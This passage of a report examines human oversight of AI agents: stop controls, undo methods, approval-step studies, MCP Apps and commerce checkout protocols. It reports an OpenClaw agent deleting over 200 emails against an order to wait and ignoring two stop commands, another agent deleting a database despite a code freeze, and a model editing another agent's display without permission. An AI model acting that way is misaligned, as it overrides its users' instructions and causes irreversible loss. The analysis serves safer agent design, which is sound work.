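OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and message from a phone. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

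The agent started deleting emails with one terminal command after another, including what it called a "nuclear option" to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue posted screenshots of the conversation, which Willison (2026) transcribed.

Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. She then ordered it to stop twice, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. It kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and killed all its processes. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

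Yue believes the cause was compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The main inbox was much larger than the test inbox, and the summary may have left out the order to wait. But CoClaw, a site that analysed the incident, notes that nobody has independently confirmed this explanation. The order may still have been in the context when the model failed to follow it.

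The agent admitted breaking the rule only after Yue complained that she hadn't approved the deletions, so its admission doesn't settle the question. It also promised that this wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but the promise gave her no more protection than her original instruction had.

It is unclear how many of the emails Yue recovered. At least one command moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. It is also unclear whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything in response. Their documentation already described ways to interrupt the agent or make it wait for approval of a plan, but CoClaw couldn't tell whether Yue had set them up.

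### Why a stop message may not stop the agent

Lemkin and Yue each gave their most important rule as a sentence in a chat. The model reads that sentence along with everything else in its context, then chooses an action. The rule fails if the software drops it from the context, or if the model gives more weight to something else, such as finishing the job.

A message sent during the work can also come too late, because an agent usually reads new messages only between actions. Suppose an agent runs a single command that deletes 200 emails, ten per second. The user notices after two seconds and types "stop", but the agent doesn't read the message until the command ends 18 seconds later, when all 200 emails are gone.

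Yue's case may have been different, because the screenshots show several separate commands. The agent may have read her messages between commands and carried on, or the software may have held the messages until the whole job was done. Both would look the same from her phone.

Software outside the model can enforce a stop whatever the model does. The model only requests an action, and an ordinary program carries it out, so that program can check each request first:

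```
before each tool call:
    if the user has pressed stop: end the run
    if the tool is switched off: refuse the call
    if the tool needs approval: wait for the user's answer
    run the tool
```

The model can't override these checks. But they run only before an action, so a stop button built this way would still let the 18 seconds pass. To interrupt a command already running, the software also has to kill the process, as Yue did by hand. She could do so because the agent was running on her own computer. Someone using an agent on a company's remote computer has to rely on the stop button the company provides.

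The checks also cover only the tools they were set up for. Yue's agent worked through a terminal, where one tool can delete emails, files or almost anything else. An approval rule for a "delete email" tool wouldn't have caught a terminal command that did the same thing. Withholding access is safer, for example by giving the agent a login that can read email but not delete it. Replit similarly withheld access to its live databases.

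### Ways to undo an agent's actions

When a stop comes too late, the user needs a way to repair the damage. Three methods help with different kinds of action: returning to a saved state, holding changes back until someone has reviewed them, and taking a second action that offsets the first.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Lemkin recovered his records because Replit could restore the database to an earlier state. Neon, which supplied the databases, kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days.

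Restoring a checkpoint also removes the good changes made since. Suppose the last checkpoint is from 9:00, a customer signs up at 9:40 and the agent deletes the customer table at 10:00. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the table but loses the new customer. A system that records every change can return to 9:59 and keep both. Replit says it now offers this for live databases, with 7 or 28 days of history depending on the plan.

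Users also have to know what a rollback covers. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that by default a rollback restores the code but not the database. The user has to tick a box to include the development database, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. Someone who clicks "Rollback to here" in a hurry could get the old code back and still be missing the data.

The rollback also returns the agent's conversation to the checkpoint, which removes its record of the mistake. The user may have to explain what went wrong, or the agent could repeat the mistake.

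Actions by agents that use a whole computer are harder to undo, because these agents change files, installed programs and running processes as well as databases. In June 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab released two open-source systems to save and restore all of this together. The announcement, *StateFork* (2026), is named after one of them.

#### Staged changes

With a staged change, the agent prepares the work somewhere harmless and a person decides whether to apply it. On Replit, the agent can add or remove columns in the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that could remove live data and lets the user test the app on a temporary copy. It applies the changes to the live database only after the user approves.

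The user still has to read the questions. If the agent renames the column "phone" to "mobile", Replit asks the user to confirm that this is a rename, and drops the column's data if they don't. People who approve requests out of habit could lose every customer's phone number this way, even though the agent never touched the live database.

#### Compensating actions

Some actions happen in another company's system, where the user can't restore a checkpoint. The agent may still be able to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund after a charge or a cancellation after a hotel booking. Developers can prepare these in advance. AgentGit, a software library for agents, includes a registry where a program can look up how to reverse each tool call.

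Undoing a completed purchase rarely restores things to how they were. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and a traveller who decides they want the room after all may find it gone. Stopping before the purchase is complete costs less, because the shop can cancel the checkout or let it expire.

Before anyone can compensate for an agent's actions, they have to know which ones went through, and killing the agent halfway can make that hard to tell. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, gives the example of a program that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. If the program saved a record of the charge, it can restart and send only the receipt, but without that record it could charge the customer again.

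The usual safeguard against charging twice is to attach the same unique number to every attempt at a payment, so that the payment company recognises a repeat. A person who takes over after a crash and pays by hand doesn't have that number, so they should first check the account for an earlier charge.

#### Actions that nobody can reverse

Suppose an agent emails a confidential customer list to a competitor. Restoring the sender's computer doesn't remove the list from the competitor's inbox. The sender can ask the competitor to delete it, but can't make anyone forget what they have read. A staged change would have helped, because the agent could have saved the email as a draft for a person to send. Once the email is sent, none of the three methods works, so systems such as Magentic-UI try to identify irreversible actions beforehand.

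How reversible an action is depends on the system as well as the action. Lemkin got his deleted database back because the hosting company had kept a history of it.

### How often the software requires a person's approval

Two studies from 2026 examined how often developers build in approval steps, where a person can refuse an action before the agent takes it. Neither looked for emergency stops like the one Yue needed.

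#### Automated workflows on n8n

n8n is a platform where users automate work by connecting steps in a diagram, such as "new email arrives", "model writes a reply" and "send". Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, collected 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. They traced each path from the model to an outside action, such as sending a message or updating a database, and recorded what stood in between.

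| What stands between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only automatic steps, such as a rule or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person, on at least one path | 167 | 2.8% |
| The model's output reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| The researchers could not trace the model's step | 372 | 6.2% |

Without the last two rows, 167 of 4,268 workflows (3.9%) include a person. Even that may overstate the protection, because a workflow with five paths to an outside action counts as including a person even if a person guards only one of them.

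The method also misses some human control. One template checks Gmail every 15 minutes, has a model write replies and saves them as drafts. A person has to send the drafts, but the method doesn't count this because the workflow has no approval step. The templates are public examples, and a company that adapts one may add its own checks. The researchers studied the designs, not what happened when people ran them.

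The workflows that do include a person can be careful. In one, a model drafts content and the workflow asks a reviewer for approval by Slack or email. It publishes the content if the reviewer approves, follows a separate path if they refuse, and refers the decision to a manager if nobody answers in time. Another workflow processes invoices, using automatic checks for the clear cases and leaving the ambiguous ones to a person. This saves the reviewer time, but an invoice that the model has misread in a plausible way may never reach them.

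Stopping automatically after an error is also rare. Tang, Zhou and Chen found 5,383 places where a workflow specified how to handle an error, and only 111 of them were steps that stop the workflow and report the problem. Retrying or carrying on was much more common.

#### Applications that use MCP

The second study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), examined the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that lets AI applications call tools and read data offered by outside servers. The researchers call the applications they studied "MCPApps", which are different from MCP Apps, an extension for showing a company's interface inside a chat.

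MCP leaves each application to decide how much control to give the user. The researchers looked for three kinds:

| Control | How it works | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | The tool doesn't run until the user allows it | 37.2% |
| Allowed list | The user switches tools or servers on or off in advance | 77.2% |
| Logging | The application records what happened | 90.8% |

The most common combination of controls, in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an allowed list with no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither an approval step nor an allowed list, so the model could run any connected tool.

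Approval steps also vary. ChatMCP displays a box that the user must answer before the tool runs. 5ire lets the user allow a tool once, always or never, so one click on "always" removes the approval step for that tool. NextChat has no approval step and passes the model's request straight to the tool.

The 37.2% is much higher than the n8n figure, but the two measure different things. An application counts if its code contains an approval step, even if users can turn that step off, whereas people often build n8n workflows to run unattended. Only about two-thirds of the MCP applications were assistants for end users, and most of the rest were tools for developers. The sample excludes commercial products whose code isn't public. A language model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with the researchers on 96.5% of labels in a check of 30 applications.

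The tools agents use are becoming riskier. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change something, rather than only read it, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

For someone in Yue's position, an allowed list could have let the agent read her email but not delete it, as long as the list covered the terminal too. An approval step would have paused the first deletion until she answered. Logging would only have shown her which emails she had lost.

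## MCP Apps: a company's interface inside the chat

MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, lets the company behind a tool put its own interface in the conversation. A person can use it to pick a seat or check a clause in a contract, which an approval step doesn't help with. The agent can find out what the person did in the interface.

Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had already built MCP-UI, an open-source project for sending interfaces over MCP, and OpenAI had released the Apps SDK, a toolkit for building interactive apps inside ChatGPT. The two systems were incompatible, so a company had to adapt its screens to each host. In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol project announced a common standard, proposed by Salomon, Yosef and maintainers at Anthropic and OpenAI. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef et al., 2025) set out the specification, and the stable version followed on 26 January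 2026.

### From a tool call to a working screen

Autodesk's *Embedding APS Viewer in AI Chats with MCP Apps* (2026) explains how the design-software company put its existing 3D viewer into a chat. The user types "Show me the Snowdon Architecture design", and the following happens:

1. The model looks up the design's ID with other tools, then calls a tool named preview-design.
2. The tool's description includes the address of an interface, and the host fetches that page from the MCP server.
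3. The host shows the page in a sandboxed iframe, which prevents it from reading or changing the rest of the chat application.
4. The host passes the tool's result to the page. The model gets a one-line confirmation, while the viewer gets the data it needs to load the building.
5. The user turns the building around and clicks a wall. The viewer sends the wall's ID to the host, which can pass it on to the model.

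The user can now ask "What material is this?" without describing the wall. Autodesk writes that the AI knows which element the user means, but the message in its sample code contains only ID numbers, so the model still needs a tool to look up the material.

Autodesk reused its viewer with few changes. It built a single-file page that loads the viewer and added a few lines of code to exchange messages with the host. The server signs in with its own account, which can only view designs, so the user doesn't have to log in. Logging in is a common reason for a takeover. But the server's account also determines which designs people can see, so a company with confidential designs would have to check who is asking.

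In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, which volunteers maintain, listed these hosts as supporting MCP Apps: Claude on the web and desktop, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Cursor, Goose, Postman, MCPJam, Archestra.AI and PostHog Code. In late November, Model Context Protocol's developer page *MCP Apps* had a shorter list: ChatGPT, Claude, VS Code, Goose, Postman, MCPJam, mcp-use and Alpic Playground. In any other application, the tool returns text, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, and the user has to describe their choice in words.

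### Telling the agent what the person did

When a person clicks something in the interface, the interface can send the host three kinds of message that matter for handoff. The examples in the table come from an imaginary seat map.

| What the interface sends | What the host does | Does the model learn of it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the chat | Adds it to the conversation as if the user had typed it | Yes, and it normally replies | "Find me something cheaper in this row" |
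| An update to the model's context | Stores it for the model's later turns, without starting a reply | Yes, but perhaps not until the user's next message | "Seat 14C selected" |
| A call to a tool that only the interface may use | Passes the call to the company's server | Not unless the interface also reports it | Load the seats on the upper deck |

Salomon and Yosef used a funnel, a chart of how many customers drop out at each stage of a purchase or sign-up, to demonstrate a visible message. When the user clicked a stage, the conversation continued with a follow-up about it. AI Engineer's *MCP-UI* (2026), an account of their talk, also describes a playlist that shows how an interface and the model can get out of sync.

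A user asks Claude for a playlist, and the songs appear in an interface connected to Spotify. The user marks one as a favourite. If the interface saves this directly to Spotify without notifying the host, the conversation has no record of it. When the user later says "add more like the one I just saved", Claude can't identify the song.

Sending the save through the host doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the host can forward the call to the server without adding anything to the model's context. An interface can also change a Shopify basket directly and only notify the host, so Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), a report on another talk by Salomon and Yosef, overgeneralizes when it describes clicks as going to the host and back through the model.

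The developer therefore has to send a context update as well. Each update overwrites the one before, and the host should give the model only the latest. Suppose the user saves Song A and then Song B, and the interface sends "saved Song A" followed by "saved Song B". Claude would receive only the second update. Sending the full list of favourites each time would give Claude both songs.

Even so, users no longer have to describe their changes to the agent, as they did with Operator and Magentic-UI. The interface can report a change without including a card number typed on the same screen. But the agent depends on the company's developers to make the interface report everything that matters.

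#### Keeping a step away from the agent

A company can also reserve a decision for the person by letting only the interface call the tool that carries it out. If a hotel sets up its "confirm booking" tool this way, the host must hide the tool from the model, so the model can't confirm the booking by mistake.

This protection has two gaps. The restriction proves that the call came from the interface, but not that a person clicked, because the interface's code can make the same call. And a host that doesn't support MCP Apps might ignore the restriction and offer the tool to the model like any other. Salomon and colleagues recommend that servers check what the host supports before offering tools with interfaces, and the hotel's server would need to make the same check before offering this tool.

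### What hosts must check, and what they may skip

An embedded interface is one company's code running inside another company's application. Salomon and colleagues list several ways an attacker could misuse it, such as running tools without permission, sending private data elsewhere or imitating a login page. Their specification includes protections against these attacks, but hosts don't have to use all of them.

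| Protection | How it works | What the host has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The interface can't read or change the page around it | Required |
| Declared addresses | The interface can contact only the web addresses its developer listed in advance | Required to block all others |
| Pre-declared template | The server registers the page before any tool runs, so the host can inspect it | Inspection is up to the host |
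| Loggable messages | The interface and host exchange messages in a structured format that the host can record | The format is required, and recording is recommended |
| Consent | The host asks the person before it passes on a call that the interface started | Optional |

A pre-declared template separates the page from the data that later fills it, so the host can scan the page for suspicious code and save a fingerprint to detect changes. But Autodesk's page loads the viewer's scripts from Autodesk's servers. Scanning the page doesn't check those scripts, and Autodesk could change them afterwards.

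Logs help people work out what happened, but they don't stop an action. For example, someone could check whether the interface called a payment tool before or after the user pressed a button, provided the interface reported the button press.

#### Consent is optional

According to the Model Context Protocol project's launch announcement, hosts "can require explicit approval" for tool calls that the interface starts, but they don't have to. For example, a contract tool might show a document with a "Send" button that emails it to the other party. The specification allows one host to ask "Allow this tool to send an email?" after the click and another to send the email immediately.

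The company can't tell which kind of host it's dealing with. According to the Model Context Protocol project's guide for Ruby developers, the host is responsible for consent, and the server receives only ordinary requests. A company that always wants a confirmation has to build one into its own interface.

A good reason to leave consent optional is that the person has already clicked "Send", and asking again after every click would add to approval fatigue. But a click shows consent only if the button does what its label says. A deceptive interface could attach a purchase to a button marked "Show details", or start a tool call when nobody has clicked anything. A prompt from the host would give the person a chance to catch this.

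The host could ask the user only about calls that change something. Autodesk marks its preview tool as read-only, so a host could let that call through and stop one that deletes a design. But the server supplies the mark, so a dishonest server could put it on any tool.

Messages that an interface sends to the chat carry a similar risk. The host adds them under the user's name, and asking for consent is optional here too. An interface could post "Yes, go ahead and book it" without the user's agreement, and the model would probably treat the message as the user's own. A well-designed host would clearly show which messages came from an interface.

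Claude asks for permission before it displays an interface. In its instructions for trying one, Anthropic tells the user to click "Always allow", which presumably stops Claude from asking about that tool again. The user makes this choice before seeing the interface.

#### Seeing the source as well as the answer

An embedded interface can also help people check an agent's work. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation published Andrew Espira's demonstration for hospital billing offices. Before an office bills Medicare for a knee replacement, someone has to check that the patient's records meet the published coverage policy. In the demonstration, the agent gives its guidance in the chat, and an embedded interface shows the official policy next to it.

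The policy text goes to the reviewer without passing through the model, so the model can't shorten or misquote it. Tang and colleagues' participants often overlooked what the agent hadn't selected. Showing the full document puts those missing parts on the screen, but reviewers still have to read it. Espira's example is a demonstration and doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes.

### Elicitation: asking the person with a form

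MCP also has a simpler way to get input from a person, called elicitation. modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients* quotes Claude Code's documentation, which says servers can "request structured input from you mid-task". Suppose a tool is partway through a hotel booking and needs the guest's arrival time. The server asks the host for it, the host shows the user a form, and the tool continues with the answer.

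The host draws the form itself, so forms can look the same for every company, and none of the company's code runs inside the chat. This works for entering an arrival time or choosing between two room types, but not for a seat map or a 3D model, where the person has to look around before deciding.

The two methods also differ in whether the agent waits. A tool that uses elicitation can't finish until it has the answer, but a tool that opens a seat map can return its result as soon as the map appears, and the model may start the next step while the user is still choosing. The developer can add "Wait for the user to select a seat" to the text the tool returns, but the wait then depends on the model following an instruction, as Lemkin's code freeze did.

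Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients* lists elicitation and MCP Apps as separate features, so a company can't assume that every host offers both. A developer might offer the seat map where the host supports MCP Apps, and otherwise use a form that asks for a window or an aisle seat.

### When a call is cancelled or the interface closes

The host must notify the interface if a tool call is cancelled for any reason, for example because the user pressed stop, the model failed, or a safety filter intervened. nanoHUB's developer guide *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)* advises developers to then stop any loading animation and keep the interface's state consistent.

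The cancellation notice doesn't undo what the server has already done. If the user stops a booking just after the airline has reserved seat 14C, the interface receives the notice, but the airline may still be holding the seat. The developer has to make the interface check with the server before showing the seat as free, and provide a way to release it.

The host must also notify the interface before closing it. Waiting for a response to prevent data loss is recommended but not required. nanoHUB tells developers to save quickly and expect the interface to disappear. A form with twenty fields is safer if it saves each field to the company's server as the user completes it. Otherwise, closing the chat could lose as much work as a timeout on the American visa form.

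#### When the screen and the model disagree

Autodesk's sample code shows how easily the model's information can go out of date. When the user's selection changes, the viewer updates the model's context only if at least one object is selected. If the user clicks a wall and then clicks empty space to clear the selection, the model's context still contains the wall. If the user then asks "What material is this?" about something else, the model may answer about the wall.

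The code also needs to report an empty selection. Other causes are outside the interface's control. The user might remove a favourite song in Spotify's own app, or the host might reject a context update, in which case the interface receives an error that its code has to handle.

The specification defines messages for keeping the two in agreement, but has no rule for deciding which is right when they differ. For anything with consequences, the company's server is the best authority, because the booking or payment happens there. An agent about to cancel a hotel room should therefore look up the booking with a tool instead of relying on the last update from the screen, much as Yin and colleagues recommended for web agents.

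### Whether the interface lasts

Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, argue that MCP Apps is too limited because each tool call produces a separate interface that exists only within its own turn of the conversation. The interface doesn't build up information during the task or change as the agent does more work, so the user has to go back to typing messages.

Under the MCP Apps specification, an interface can float above the chat while the user keeps talking. It can fetch new data, and its updates remain available to the model in later turns. But the agent has no standard way to change a screen that is already open. Suppose a user spends five minutes finding the right corner of a building, then asks the agent to show another version of the design. The model calls the tool again, and the host opens a new viewer without the user's camera angle or selection, unless the developer has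 saved them.

Restarting is also slow for large applications. Salomon said Autodesk users have to wait each time the viewer starts. He and Yosef described two proposed remedies in April 2026. Reusable views would let the host send new data to an interface that is already running. App Tools would let the interface offer its own tools to the agent, which could then fill in a form or press a button on the open screen.

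Neither had reached a stable version by late November. The January specification was still current, and it lists saving and restoring an interface's state as a possible future addition. The developers' toolkit had moved to version 2 without changing the messages between interface and host. MCP itself had a major revision in July, but that concerned other matters. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a preview of the revision, describes changes such as removing sessions from the connection between host and server. Xie and Xie's criticism of separate instances therefore still applies to the released standard.

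App Tools could also weaken the separation between the person's buttons and the agent's. If the hotel's interface includes the "Confirm booking" button as a tool, the agent can press it. To prevent this, the company would have to give the agent only harmless controls, such as changing the dates or sorting the rooms.

#### An application that lasts for the whole task

Xie and Xie propose that the agent generate a small application for the task and keep changing it until the task is finished. They describe the application's state at any moment as

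s = (V, Φ, C)

where V is what the user sees, Φ is the set of actions available to them, and C is what the agent knows about the task, including retrieved data and earlier choices. Suppose the user is comparing rental cars and moves a price filter to $500. The application sends the agent a precise event, "price below 500". The agent fetches new data if necessary and works out a change, Δ, that updates all three parts together:

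new s = s ⊕ Δ

The screen and the agent's information update in one step, so they are less likely to get out of sync than in the playlist example. The user can still type a message when no button does what they want.

Xie and Xie built a working version and tried it on scenarios that involved selecting, exploring and carrying out tasks. This shows that the idea is feasible, but not that people make fewer mistakes with it than with an interface that a company has designed and tested.

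### Screens that the agent describes or generates

With MCP Apps, a company usually supplies a finished screen. Yosef estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that this suits about 80% of cases. In the rest, no company has a suitable screen, perhaps because the task combines several services. Three other systems give the agent a larger role in making the interface.

#### A2UI: the host draws the components

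With Google's A2UI, the agent sends a structured description of the interface, such as "a list of three hotels, each with a price and a button", and the host draws the interface using its own components. Because the agent sends no program code, the host doesn't have to run code from an outside company. Hotels from two booking sites can also appear in the same style, which makes them easier to compare.

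The disadvantage is that the host can draw only the components it has. Kim and Kim (2026) note in *ABRA* that richer interactions often require extra components or task-specific code. Autodesk's viewer, for example, would be hard to rebuild from standard lists and buttons. Kim and Kim compare A2UI's design with those of other systems but didn't test it, so their paper doesn't show whether it helps people supervise an agent better.

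#### DuetUI: using the person's clicks as instructions

DuetUI, a research system, divides a task into parts and generates an interface for them. It then uses what the person does on that interface to decide what to generate next. Someone planning a trip might adjust a safety filter instead of writing another message about avoiding crowded areas, and the system would use that change when generating the next screen.

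In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each do the same three tasks on both the DuetUI system and Google's Stitch, which generates interfaces from a conversation.

| Average per task | DuetUI | Stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, in seconds | 188 | 195 |
| Time spent on prompts, in seconds | 20 | 49 |
| Rounds of input and response | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| System Usability Scale, out of 100 | 73.7 | 63.5 |
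| Predictability of the AI, out of 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

People using DuetUI spent less time writing prompts but didn't finish significantly faster. They intervened more often and in smaller steps. One said, "I feel like I can correct the AI's mistakes in real-time".

The comparison with Stitch favours DuetUI because the two systems have different purposes. One participant pointed out that Stitch designs a program that the user then has to use, while DuetUI produces the plan itself. Comparing DuetUI with and without the feedback from people's clicks is a fairer test of the main idea. Experts rated the interfaces 4.11 out of 5 with the feedback and 3.80 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study supports DuetUI as a whole, but gives only weak evidence that clicks are useful instructions for an agent.

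Recovery was a weak point. In five cases the system couldn't generate a valid interface even after three retries. When people changed their minds, for example from adopting a dog to adopting a cat, several pressed "Regenerate Interface" instead of correcting the system in the conversation, and one of them felt that the system had failed. As with other agents, starting again is safe only before the system has carried out any of the task.

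#### ABRA: publishing what each action means

In an ordinary interface, only the program's code specifies what a click does. ABRA, which Kim and Kim released in October 2026, makes that meaning available to the person and to every agent involved. Its four reusable displays are graphs, tables, text and galleries. When an agent sets one up, it also publishes what the actions mean in that task. In a project, for example, drawing a line between two points might make one step depend on another, while in a social network it would mean that two people know each other.

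The display handles simple actions itself, such as sorting a table. Actions that change the content go to the agent that owns the display, and the agent decides how to respond. In an example about the football World Cup, the user shortens "Forward" to "FW" in one cell, and the agent offers to do the same for the whole column. When the user connects two matches in a way the tournament doesn't allow, the agent rejects the connection.

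This could improve the handback, because the agent receives "added a dependency between these steps" instead of a record of mouse movements. It also lets the agent refuse a person's change. That is useful when the change would make a fixture list impossible, but the person needs a way to overrule the agent when it is wrong about the rules.

Kim and Kim tested whether models could use the system correctly. Each model had to create displays, respond to actions on its own displays, and request an action on another agent's display. The table shows how often each model produced a valid operation.

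| Model | Create a display | Respond to an action | Request another agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 100% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.9% | 98.0% | 66.7% |

A model can choose a valid operation that is wrong for the task. The models chose exactly the expected set of displays in only 33% to 53% of runs, often leaving one out. The meanings Haiku published for actions were good only 76% of the time, because it tended to repeat an action's name without explaining its effect. A person can't tell from "Add edge: adds an edge" what will happen to the project plan.

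GPT-5.4-mini's failures in the last column matter more for oversight because in 24 of the 33, it tried to edit the other agent's display directly instead of requesting one of the published actions. Software that checks who owns a display could block such an edit, but a published rule alone evidently doesn't stop every model from trying. Each model had only one turn, so the test doesn't show whether it would have corrected itself. Kim and Kim haven't yet tested whether people understand the published meanings or work better with them than with chat.

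## Universal Commerce Protocol: rules for handing a purchase to the buyer

MCP Apps lets each host decide whether to ask for consent when someone presses a button in an embedded interface, even if the button spends money. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases through AI agents, is stricter. It specifies when a shop can require the buyer to act, how to hand the purchase over to them, and who may place the order.

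Google introduced UCP in January 2026. The blogger cz writes in *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)* that Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, among others. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) records that Stripe joined Google and Shopify on its governing council in April, and that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gained seats on its technical council.

Handa (2026) argued in a talk at W3C, the web standards body, that a protocol can't impose a single workflow on every business, because their checkout, delivery and loyalty rules vary. UCP therefore standardises the messages between the host and the shop, and leaves each shop to decide when it needs the buyer to step in.

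### The agent prepares the order and the buyer places it

UCP's *Checkout Capability* lets an agent add items to a checkout and select a delivery address. The agent must then pass the checkout to a "trusted and deterministic UI", where the buyer reviews the details and places the order. Deterministic software always handles the same input in the same way, but a language model may not.

Suppose a user asks for two bags of coffee and the agent adds twelve to the cart. The agent might still report in the chat that it added two. A deterministic review screen takes the quantity from the shop's record and shows twelve. The buyer must also press a button to place the order, so the agent can't treat a chat reply like "looks good" as permission to buy.

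If the shop has all the information it needs, the host can show its own review screen and send the order when the buyer confirms. Otherwise, the buyer continues on the shop's page, either inside the chat or in a browser.

#### The exception for signed payment mandates

The buyer doesn't have to place the order by hand if the host and the shop both support an extension based on AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* describes how they work in a purchase:

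1. The shop signs the checkout, for example two items at $25 each plus $4 tax.
2. The host verifies the shop's signature before showing the checkout to the user.
3. The user agrees, and the host or the user's digital wallet signs two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the full checkout, including the shop's signature. The payment mandate authorises the payment.
4. The shop verifies the checkout mandate and compares its terms with the current checkout. The payment company verifies the payment mandate.

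The comparison in step 4 fails if the total has risen from $54 to $60 since the user agreed. Once the host and the shop have agreed to use mandates for a checkout, neither can drop the proof by returning to the ordinary process.

A person still has to consent, even when the host signs for the user. In that case, UCP requires explicit consent through "trusted, deterministic channels", which sounds much like the ordinary review screen, so the main benefit is evidence for the shop.

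The exception matters more when the user isn't there. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes open mandates, which limit the agent to certain shops and items. For example, a user could authorise the agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes later from either of two shops. The user then has to think of every important limit in advance. Someone who forgets to rule out a colour may receive shoes in that colour. Morae's users similarly didn't know to specify a flavour of sparkling water.

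The strength of the evidence depends on who signs. If the host signs with its own key, the shop has to trust that the host obtained consent. If the user's wallet signs with a key linked to their payment credential, the shop can rely on the bank or card network that issued the credential.

### Checkout states and error severities

A UCP checkout is a record that the shop controls. The host can request changes, but the shop sets the state.

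| State | Meaning | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or wrong | Tries to fix it |
| requires_escalation | The shop needs the buyer | Fixes what it can, then sends the buyer to the shop's page |
| ready_for_complete | The shop has everything it needs | Can send the order |
| complete_in_progress | The shop has accepted the request and is processing it | Waits, or shows a bank check |
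| completed | The shop has placed the order | Shows the result |
| canceled | The checkout has expired or is no longer valid | Starts a new one if necessary |

Each error in a checkout has a severity, which indicates who should deal with it.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| recoverable | The host can fix it | A phone number in the wrong format |
| requires_buyer_input | The shop needs information that its API can't accept | A delivery window |
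| requires_buyer_review | The checkout is complete, but the buyer has to authorise it | An order over $500 |

The January version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* had only these three. The April version added "unrecoverable" for cases where there is no checkout to repair, such as when every item is out of stock. The host can then try different items or send the buyer to the shop.

"Recoverable" means that the host can send a correction, but the agent may not know what the correction should be. UCP recommends this severity for out-of-stock items. If the user's usual coffee has sold out, an agent could clear the error by substituting another brand without asking. Accepting a substitute is still the user's choice, so the host shouldn't let the agent settle every recoverable error alone.

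### An order with three problems

UCP's own example is a checkout with a malformed phone number, a delivery window to choose and a total over $500, which requires extra verification. Suppose the order is for a $620 armchair. In simplified form, the host follows this procedure:

```
if there is no checkout to work on:
    try again with different details, or send the buyer to the shop
otherwise, if the host can fix an error:
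    fix it, send the update and read the shop's reply
otherwise, if the shop needs information from the buyer:
    hand over the checkout as incomplete
otherwise, if the buyer has to review the order:
    hand over the checkout as ready for final review
```

The user typed the phone number as (415) 555-0132, but the shop needs the international format. The agent changes it to +14155550132 and sends the update. The shop's reply no longer contains the phone error, but the other two errors remain and the state is requires_escalation.

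The host now sends the buyer to the continue_url, a web address the shop supplied with the checkout. The shop's page opens with the armchair, the delivery address and the corrected phone number already there. The buyer chooses Thursday morning, completes the verification and places the order. The agent fixed the phone number first, so the buyer only has to deal with the two problems that need them.

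The example procedure has a small flaw. It labels the handoff as incomplete and never reaches the line about reviewing the order, so a host that showed only this label would mention the delivery window but not the verification. But the host has both error messages and can tell the buyer about them.

Even correcting the phone number requires care, because an update replaces the whole checkout. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* warns that an update removes any field the agent leaves out, so an agent that sent only the items and the new phone number could remove the delivery address.

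#### What the continue_url carries

A shop must provide a continue_url whenever the checkout's state is requires_escalation, and should provide one at every earlier stage. UCP recommends keeping the checkout on the shop's server and putting only its ID in the URL. The URL can instead contain the items and other details.

This handoff is cleaner than taking over an agent's browser because a UCP buyer gets a checkout page that the shop designed for customers, while a person who took over from Operator got whatever page the agent had reached. But UCP only recommends preserving the checkout state, so a shop could follow the rules and still show the buyer an empty basket.

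Shopify points out that the link gives access to the buyer's checkout, so the host should share it only with that buyer and keep it out of its logs. The host should also reject links that don't use HTTPS, but it can't require the domain to match the shop's, because the link may lead to Shop Pay or another Shopify domain.

#### Warnings the host has to show

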